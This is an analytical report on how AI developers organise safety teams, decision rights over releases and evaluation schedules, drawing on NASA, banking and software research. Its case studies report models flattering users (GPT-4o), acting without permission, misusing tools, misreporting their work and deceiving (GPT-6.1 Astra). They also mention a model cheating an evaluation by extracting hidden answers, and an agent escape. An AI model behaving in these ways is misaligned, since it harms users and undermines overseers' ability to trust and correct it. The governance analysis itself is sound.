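After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA created an engineering and safety centre whose specialists could run tests without relying on the programme's analysis. It also gave named engineers the authority to set technical standards and approve exceptions, then replaced this arrangement with a broader system a few years later. Under that system, programme managers answer for cost and schedule through one chain, while technical authority runs through the chief engineer and the directors of the field centres. Engineers still work on programmes every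 day, but they can take a disagreement up the technical chain.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of its foam. NASA's administrator overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, although that does not show who was right. The administrator did hear the objection before launch, whereas the engineers worried about Columbia had not managed to get their concerns to the person responsible for the decision.

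The shuttle's 22 missions after Columbia, all flown without losing a crew, are weak evidence for the new structure. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68% ((111/113)^22). NASA had also changed the foam and begun to inspect shuttles in orbit. Investigations have a selection problem too, because they examine the flight that failed. Between the two disasters NASA flew 87 missions without losing a crew, under broadly similar safety arrangements. The board's account of how money and missing expertise weakened the safety staff is still persuasive, because it explains how the warning failed to get through.

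### How far this applies to AI developers

The bank studies concern who manages the most senior risk officer. They do not compare risk analysts who sit beside traders with analysts who work on another floor. An AI developer could have its head of safety report to the board, in line with the bank evidence, and still embed every tester in a research team. The head of OpenAI's safety teams reports to a vice president within research, which puts those teams further from the board than either kind of risk officer that Aebi and colleagues compared. Direct access to a board committee could make up for some of that distance.

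A board may also provide weaker protection at an AI company than at a bank. When a bank's loans fail, its shareholders lose money, so the directors who represent them have a reason to want a strong risk officer. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no part of the developer. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors care about those people, or if the law makes the company pay for the harm.

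Other differences favour embedding. Bank risk staff have established measures for many of the bank's positions, although several banks found in 2007 that they had missed large exposures. Safety testers, by contrast, often do not know what a new model can do and need the researchers' help to find out. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, with hardware that NASA had used for two decades, so a separate authority had time to study each launch. An AI developer may have a new model ready before an outside reviewer has understood the previous one.

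Independence therefore probably matters most for senior people who judge results, and embedding for the people who produce them.

### Mixed designs

A developer can combine the two by embedding the testers and keeping the reviewers separate. The testers work in research, run evaluations and help fix what they find. A small review group reports to the chief executive or a board committee, has its own budget, and writes its own recommendation. Suppose a tester reports that a release candidate completed a simulated cyberattack in four of ten runs, just below the company's threshold. A reviewer reads the transcripts, sees that three of the failed runs ended because the test server crashed, and asks for a rerun. The tester might have noticed the crashes too, but the reviewer has less reason to overlook them because she has no launch date to meet.

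This works only if the reviewer can read the transcripts and has the computing power to repeat a test. Otherwise she is in the same position as NASA's safety staff before 2003. The testers should also send raw results to her and their research manager at the same time, so the manager cannot decide what she sees. This design takes more work, since two groups must understand each model.

OpenAI's outside placements divide the work in a similar way. According to ITPro, Goodfire will help to debug training runs, with OpenAI's researchers as its "primary audience", while METR will assess alignment and monitoring. Internal reviewers could borrow a rule from a third placement, Apollo's. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo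 can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Under a similar rule inside a company, research managers could correct a reviewer's facts but not soften her judgement, and she would list anything she had been unable to examine.

In a second design, which resembles NASA's later arrangement, each tester reports to a research manager who directs the daily work and a safety manager who decides pay and promotion. But if the research manager writes the annual review and the safety manager only adds a comment, the tester in practice reports only to the research manager. Each manager can also assume that the other has dealt with a finding, so the company needs a rule that serious results go to both on the same day.

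Companies can also rotate staff. A tester might spend nine months with a research group and then return to a central safety team, where for a while she could not evaluate any model she had helped build. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors, and companies could apply the same idea to employees. But each rotation removes someone who has just learned how the research group works.

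The table suggests when to use each design and what tends to go wrong first. Capture means the team has begun to judge a model the way its builders would like. Isolation means the team has lost touch with the work it is supposed to examine. The signs come from reasoning about incentives and from the cases above, and nobody has tested them as predictors at AI developers.

| Design | Conditions that favour it | First sign of capture | First sign of isolation |
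|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | Frequent releases; problems that are easiest to fix during training | Testers repeat a worrying test until the model passes, then report only the last run | Researchers plan the next training run without the tester |
| Independent team | Severe possible harm; strong pressure to ship; a team with its own engineers and computing power | The group under review chooses whom the team may interview | The team learns about a release candidate from the launch calendar |
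| Embedded testers with a separate reviewer | A large developer; tests that a second person can repeat | The reviewer accepts summaries in place of transcripts | The reviewer's report arrives after the decision |
| Two reporting lines | A few specialists whom several groups need; managers who talk often | The research manager writes the only performance review | The safety manager does not know what the tester is doing this week |
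| Rotation | Long projects that need close collaboration | Managers keep extending the same placements | New arrivals spend weeks waiting for access |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A reviewer may always agree with the testers because the testers are good. To check, the company can ask her to write down her conclusion before she sees theirs.

For a large developer with frequent releases, embedded testers and a separate reviewer look like the best starting point. The testers stay close to the model, while the reviewer's career depends on someone who isn't responsible for a launch. Smaller safety teams cannot staff both roles. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, Chloé Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, and one person cannot join every project and also review them all independently. A company with only a few safety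 staff would probably do better to embed them, give a safety manager control over their pay, and let that manager take disagreements directly to the chief executive or the board.

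## Deciding who can stop a release

Whether a safety team can stop a launch depends on its decision rights, meaning its formal authority over releases. A head of safety who reports directly to the board may still lack that power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put their most capable models through a safety review before release, but senior executives generally make the final decision.

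### Four grades of power

A safety team has the least power when it only advises, because executives can decide without waiting for its opinion. Under required consultation, executives must hear the team's recommendation before they decide, but they can reject it. A team with an overridable veto can stop a release unless a named executive overrides it. If the team has a final veto, no executive can restart the release.

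Suppose a model is due out on Tuesday, and on the Friday before, a tester finds that it will explain how to get past the screening at a company that sells synthetic DNA. If her team can only advise, the product lead may not read her message until after the launch. If the rules require consultation, someone must listen to her before the launch, though the conversation might be brief. An overridable veto stops the launch until the chief executive signs a statement accepting the risk, while a final veto stops it until her team withdraws the objection.

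A determined executive can launch over the safety team's objections under either required consultation or an overridable veto. If the executive does nothing, however, the launch goes ahead under consultation but is blocked under a veto until somebody senior takes responsibility in writing. An executive who would leave a worrying email unanswered may hesitate to sign that statement.

A final veto offers the most protection when commercial pressure is greatest. But its holders lose little from a needless delay, and their tests will sometimes raise false alarms. A final veto also gives executives a strong reason to appoint someone who will never use it. An overridable veto is probably the better default, as long as every override is in writing and reaches the board before launch. A company could still give a board committee a final veto under a few conditions defined in advance. This advice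 rests on reasoning about incentives, since nobody has compared these powers across AI developers.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a model is released depends on who has the burden of proof as well as who has the right to decide. Imagine a trial in which novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure slightly better with a model's help, by a margin that could be due to chance. The company releases the model if the safety team must prove it dangerous, but if the people who want to release it must prove it safe enough, they have to run a larger trial or add safeguards first. A safety team with modest formal powers may therefore stop more releases under the second rule than a team with a veto would under the first.

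A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, so a company would need to explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to release.

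On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Under OpenAI's proposed principles, the team training a model would write a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from another team would then write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would review the result. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist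 as reviewers, each with a veto over the training run. The research leaders responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Giving several people a veto makes it easier to stop a run than to approve one. Suppose a run has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, at least one will object 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). But if each also objects to 10% of sound runs, the three will stop about 27% of them (1 − 0.9^3). Real reviewers read the same document and tend to miss the same things, so three vetoes will catch fewer flaws than in this calculation. At OpenAI, the reviewers may also be less independent because the head of safety works under a vice president of research and safety, who may be one of the other reviewers.

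The proposal leaves it unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. In November OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes that were slowing its releases, so it appears to have adopted at least part of the proposal.

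Safety cases can also fail because the people preparing them assume the system is safe, and OpenAI's dissenting report might help to prevent this. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the people preparing the case missed the hazard because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. A team that has spent months on a model may make the same assumption about its own work, and a dissenter who gets two days and no access to the training logs is unlikely to correct it.

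### How the decision works at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the main rules and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Staff first run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence. A separate Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.

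The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Its requests should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group formally has only the power to advise. It normally reviews every deployment the framework covers, but OpenAI's leaders may decide without its participation, a rule meant to prevent the group from blocking a decision by delaying its answer. The leaders also choose the group's chair, who settles its internal disagreements, and appoint its members for one-year terms, so they could replace a stubborn group within a year without overriding it.

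OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the company also gave this committee authority to delay launches over safety concerns. This authority comes closest to a final veto, since the chief executive cannot overrule the board. However, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations, so it may hear about a dispute only from the leaders who have already settled it. There is no clear public example of the committee stopping a release.

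OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary, with limits for sensitive information. The Preparedness Framework does not explicitly require leaders to record why they rejected a recommendation, although the company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. The written justification of remaining risk under OpenAI's governance framework fills part of this gap. A one-page override record would also be useful, stating the recommendation, why it was rejected and who rejected it.

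### How it works at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a central role to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the company had met its safety conditions and could deploy a model. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the underlying report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The policy did not require the board or the trust to approve the release.

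Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. The officer makes the overall risk assessment, but it is unconfirmed whether the officer and the chief executive must still approve every release together.

The same revision weakened Anthropic's best-known promise, which was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful companies will set the pace. This is a serious argument, particularly if the careful company's safety research depends on having a leading model. But the revision also changes who can trigger a pause. An evaluator can show that safeguards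 are inadequate, but executives are likely to be the ones who judge the size of a lead, which means estimating what rivals have not yet released.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level that calls for protections against misuse, staff develop them and write a safety case. General release must then wait until an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

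The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave three examples of such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led in 2025, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chaired. The framework does not specify which body decides in a given case or who could reverse its decision. It is therefore less clear than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about who decides, though it is clearer about the burden of proof.

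| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Subject experts, who report to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff who write the safety case; the AGI Safety Council also advises |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | The officer on overall risk; the officer and chief executive on deployment under version 2, unconfirmed under version 3 | An unspecified governance body |
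| Who can reverse it | Board | No procedure for single releases under version 2 | Not specified |
| What staff record | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; the group's reasoning; a justification for remaining risk | Expert findings, risk reports and system cards | Safety case |

### Three decisions

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

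Before OpenAI launched the model, automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company went ahead because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

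The testers apparently had an advisory role and bore the burden of proof. Their doubts were the only evidence of a problem that the other tests could not detect, but had to outweigh those tests' favourable results. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

The account leaves out who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy and how strongly they objected. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group saw their comments. The Preparedness Framework covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an ingratiating chatbot probably fell outside the group's main task.

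#### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the evaluators had found critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's leaders still chose a staged release over keeping the model inside the company. The safety staff may have recommended a staged release, so the decision does not show that the leaders overrode them.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rules before launch. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

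The new requirements can be read as the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had written that standard into the framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical. But on 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress, and the September announcement still linked to the page about the 2025 version. OpenAI seems to have treated the threshold as a reason to slow down, but it slowed down less than the written rule suggests it should have.

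Several facts that would show who had influence are not public, including the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any dissent within the group, and whether the board committee reviewed the launch. It is also unclear how much leaders knew about one worrying result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's system card at launch included a section on the institute's alignment tests, so leaders probably had some of the institute's findings, though not necessarily this one.

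#### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Mint reported that the safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

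The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, called avoiding "laziness". Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that there was a trade-off between this and staying within the user's limits. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may do so even when the obstacle is a permission it lacks.

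Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence that safety findings can influence a release. OpenAI gave up a planned release for reasons that it said came directly from alignment tests. The decision also fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a launch. But days earlier, OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models after another escape by an agent, and politicians and the press were watching closely. OpenAI said the escaped agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, Mint reported, but the incident may still have made the company's leaders more cautious. Without the incident and the outside attention, the same test results might not have stopped the release.

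Jain's statement gave no failure rates or pass mark and did not identify who made the decision. The head of safety may have vetoed the release or only explained the chief executive's decision. OpenAI may yet release a corrected version. News reports used words like "scrapped" and "shelved", but in November the company described holding models back when it needed more time.

### What the EU Code asks

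The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from such models.

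The Code assigns oversight of risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product, are responsible for it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the overseers assurance that the process works. Companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

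The executive who supports and monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. Mia Glaese runs both research and safety at OpenAI, so she could own the risk under the Code's model but would be a poor fit for the monitoring role. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. The Code treats a company that adopts this division as having met the duty, but a company could argue that a different arrangement is just as good.

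OpenAI's governance framework makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under EU rules, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. It does not name the people who hold the other responsibilities. The Code requires companies to decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed, but it does not require them to give a safety officer a veto. A developer can therefore assign all four responsibilities properly and still let its chief executive override every warning.

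### How a gate fails

Vague thresholds are the most common weakness. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves the people applying the rule to decide how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the sections on safeguards for omitting any level of assurance, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. Vague wording can also lead to disputes after a launch, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI admitted that its own wording was ambiguous.

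A team can make such a rule testable by agreeing on a number before it has results. For instance, the company might agree not to release a model if skilled attackers can get it to complete a specified dangerous task within 200 hours. Fixed numbers have drawbacks, since staff may tune the model to the test, and the team won't have set a number for a new kind of failure. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently failed a standard that OpenAI had never published in measurable form. A sensible compromise is to let people use their judgement to block a model that has passed its tests, but not to release one that has failed them.

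Exceptions can make a rule ineffective even when its threshold is clear. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but the minimum falls again if the rival weakens its protections further. Anthropic's revised pledge also depends on competitors, and Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If every leading developer can cite another to justify weaker safeguards, all of them may accept a level of risk that each would have refused alone.

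How a policy defines its scope can create less visible exceptions. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but it covers an incremental update only if capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. Many small updates could therefore add up to a large increase in capability without a full review. To prevent this, reviewers can compare each update with the last model they fully assessed, as well as with the previous version.

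A gate also fails when the company has in effect announced the result in advance. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that, before safety testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party celebrating the original GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Even if every test was sound, a tester who found a problem would have had to disrupt a planned celebration as well as delay the product. Promises to customers or investors are harder to break. Executives can reduce this pressure by keeping the date private until the reviewers have reported, and by giving customers a range of dates that the company can still meet if the reviewers say no.

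## Fitting evaluations into a fast release schedule

Testing a model thoroughly can take weeks, and a company that releases often may have its next model ready before the safety team has finished testing the last one. The company must then delay the launch, test less or find a faster way to test. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models more often in 2026 than in 2025, and outside testers usually got less time with each model than the EU's Code of Practice recommends.

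### How often developers release models

The table counts launches in the first nine months of each year. Models launched together count as one launch, and for OpenAI the table includes only its leading models.

| Developer | January to September 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September) | At least 9: Opus 4.6 (5 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
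| OpenAI | 3: GPT-4.5 (February), o3 and o4-mini (April), GPT-5 (August) | At least 4: GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 preview (26 June), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |

Anthropic's number of launches more than doubled, to roughly one every four weeks between February and September 2026. OpenAI's rose less. Mark Chen wrote in the July 2026 memo announcing OpenAI's safety reorganisation that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to PYMNTS. That sounds like a bigger change than the table shows, but Chen may have been including smaller updates or referring to the time his staff spend on each model.

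### How long testers get

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week. The following April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers spent six months on GPT-4 but had just days for o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter.

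GPT-4 is a demanding baseline because OpenAI had never prepared such a capable model for release and was still working out how to test one. Testing time for o3 also varied, with METR working on o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks while some other testers had only days.

System cards and outside evaluators' reports give more precise figures. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing times disclosed in these documents. Claude did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table gives a selection.

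| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
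| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. GPT-5 came closest to this, with METR receiving access four weeks before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better evaluation methods had made the assessment more meaningful than earlier ones. So a faster schedule doesn't have to mean less time for outside evaluators. But the UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's figure.

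*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to an unusual model or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability, and they can have little confidence in a reassuring result.

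Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, with the launch due on 5 February. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and declined to give a formal assessment.

Even a completed test may not produce a usable result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled humans take. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it discarded them, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR considered none of these figures robust and judged the model partly by other test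 scores and the general trend in AI capabilities. It did not say how long it had the model, so it is unclear whether more time would have helped. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report, so a short window must leave time for that approval.

These figures cover outside testers, who often see a model only shortly before release. A company's own team can test earlier versions for months. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses and strengthening safeguards, but developers seldom publish how much time their own staff had to test the release candidate.

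In September 2026 the UK institute lost access to some models altogether. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give the institute the model before release, although similar American organisations had access. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But on 25 September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let it test their new models. Anthropic had not explained the Mythos decision, and British officials saw it as part of a protectionist trend among American companies. There is no evidence that the release schedule caused this, so a longer schedule might not restore access.

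### A queue of release candidates

A simple example shows why a team can fall badly behind while it still has spare time. Suppose one safety team needs an average of 8 working days to test each release candidate. Candidates arrive at random, and some take much longer to test than others. If u is the share of time the team is busy, queueing theory gives the average wait before testing starts as 8 × u/(1 − u) days. (The formula assumes that both the gaps between arrivals and the testing times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.)

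If the safety team receives one candidate every 16 working days, it is busy half the time (u = 0.5) and the average wait is 8 working days. If it receives one every 10 working days, u rises to 0.8 and the average wait to 32 working days, more than six weeks. A developer would reach the faster rate if it launched a model every four weeks and sent its safety team two candidates for each launch.

The team's workload has risen by 60%, but the wait has quadrupled because the team has only two spare days in every ten to catch up. If one candidate takes 8 days longer than expected, clearing the extra backlog takes about 40 working days. The team already has too little idle time, but a manager who sees that it is idle a fifth of the time might conclude that it can take on more work.

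Candidates wait less for testing when their arrivals are scheduled, because several never arrive in the same week. If one arrives exactly every 10 days, the average wait falls from 32 days to about 13.5, even if testing times vary as much as before. If every test also takes exactly 8 days, no candidate waits. The team does the same amount of work in each case.

Few companies would let a finished model wait for 32 days. They usually set a launch date, so the safety team has to drop tests when it falls behind. Suppose a model is due out 12 working days after the candidate reaches the team, but the team needs 7 more days to finish the previous one. That leaves 5 days for tests that take 8. The team will probably keep the automated tests, which run overnight, and drop the slow ones, such as trials with human participants or a second attempt at a test that crashed. A reader of the system card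 might never learn that there was a queue, because the model launched on time and passed every test that the team ran.

### Research on rapid software releases

Software companies faced a similar problem when they moved from yearly releases to monthly or weekly ones. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal, Zou and Adams, 2012) compared versions of the Firefox web browser from before and after its 2011 switch to a six-week release cycle. It measured crash rates, how long the browser ran before crashing, and bugs that appeared after release. Under the faster cycle, users did not experience significantly more bugs and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after users started it.

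Khomh and colleagues studied only Firefox, and other things about it changed in the same period. Their results suggest that faster releases need not ruin quality, but they don't show that the shorter cycle caused either the improvement or the earlier crashes.

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä and colleagues (2015) analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 Firefox tests, most of them manual, from 2006 to 2012. The data covered five traditional and nine rapid major releases, and the researchers checked their interpretation with a Firefox quality engineer. Under rapid releases, testers covered a narrower range but examined the highest-risk features more deeply. Their work was more continuous, with a smaller rush before each release. However, they used a less varied set of tests and worked more to deadlines, and it became harder to build a large community of volunteer testers.

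Narrowing the focus makes sense when testers know which features have changed and which are most likely to break. Evaluators know much less about where a new model's problems will be. If they run fewer kinds of tests to meet a deadline, they may drop the one that would have revealed an unexpected problem.

Kula and colleagues (2019), in *Releasing Fast and Slow*, compared faster and slower teams at the Dutch bank ING. They surveyed 461 people, then checked the answers against two years of data on code quality and one year of data on delays. Rapid releases were late more often than slower ones, but by less time. Their code had higher test coverage and lower average complexity. ING did not assign release speeds at random, so teams with simpler software may have found it easier to release quickly. Staff also reported trouble with dependencies, where one team has to wait for another. A central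 safety review is a dependency for every team that wants to launch a model.

All three studies measured ordinary software quality. None included a failure as serious as a model helping someone build a weapon, so they are better evidence about how testers adapt to short release cycles than about whether a fast schedule is safe for frontier AI.

### When frequent small releases lower the risk

There is a good argument that frequent releases make software safer. If an update changes little, engineers can quickly find the cause of a fault and go back to the previous version. They also hear from users sooner and have less reason to rush a risky feature, because another release will follow in a few weeks. A team that releases once a year may push the feature through to avoid a twelve-month delay.

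Some of this applies to models. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and most users could go back to the previous version. Frequent updates also let a company improve its safeguards soon after someone finds a way around them. Releasing a model to a limited group first can provide early feedback at lower risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners tried that model before release. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and planned general release in the following weeks.

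The argument is weaker when a small change to a model greatly alters its behavior. A programmer can usually read the changed lines of code and predict which features they affect. Nobody can read a model's new weights that way, and extra training on coding could also make the model more willing to get around restrictions. A short list of changes is therefore poor evidence that a model needs few tests.

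The argument also depends on problems showing up quickly and being reversible. Users notice when a browser crashes, and the browser can report the crash automatically, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack has good reason to hide it. Withdrawing the model later does not remove what they have learned. For such risks, a developer has to do most of the testing before widening access, however small the update.

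### Ways to fit the tests in

The next table applies five remedies to the example with one candidate every 10 working days. The results follow from the example's assumptions, so they are useful for comparing the remedies but not for predicting how long a real team's queue would be.

| Change | Share of time busy | Average wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 32 days | The team drops tests to meet launch dates |
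| A second, equally skilled team shares the queue | 40% each | 1.5 days | Specialists are scarce and often cannot replace each other |
| Automation cuts the average test from 8 days to 6 | 60% | 9 days | Automated tests can miss unfamiliar failures |
| Half the candidates are small updates that need 2 days on average | 50% | 7 days | Someone may wrongly call a change small |
| Candidates arrive in reserved slots, one every 10 days | 80% | 13.5 days | A late model loses its slot |
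| One candidate arrives every 12 days instead of every 10 | 67% | 16 days | The company loses sales and rivals may get ahead |

#### More staff

Adding a second team has by far the largest effect in the example, but only because either team can evaluate any candidate. A biologist cannot take over from a cybersecurity specialist who has fallen behind. A company should look at the queue for each specialty and hire where the wait is longest. New testers also need enough computing power to run their tests without waiting for it.

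Each team would be idle 60% of the time, which an executive looking for savings might see as waste. Teams can use that time to build and repair tests, as long as they can drop the work when a release candidate arrives.

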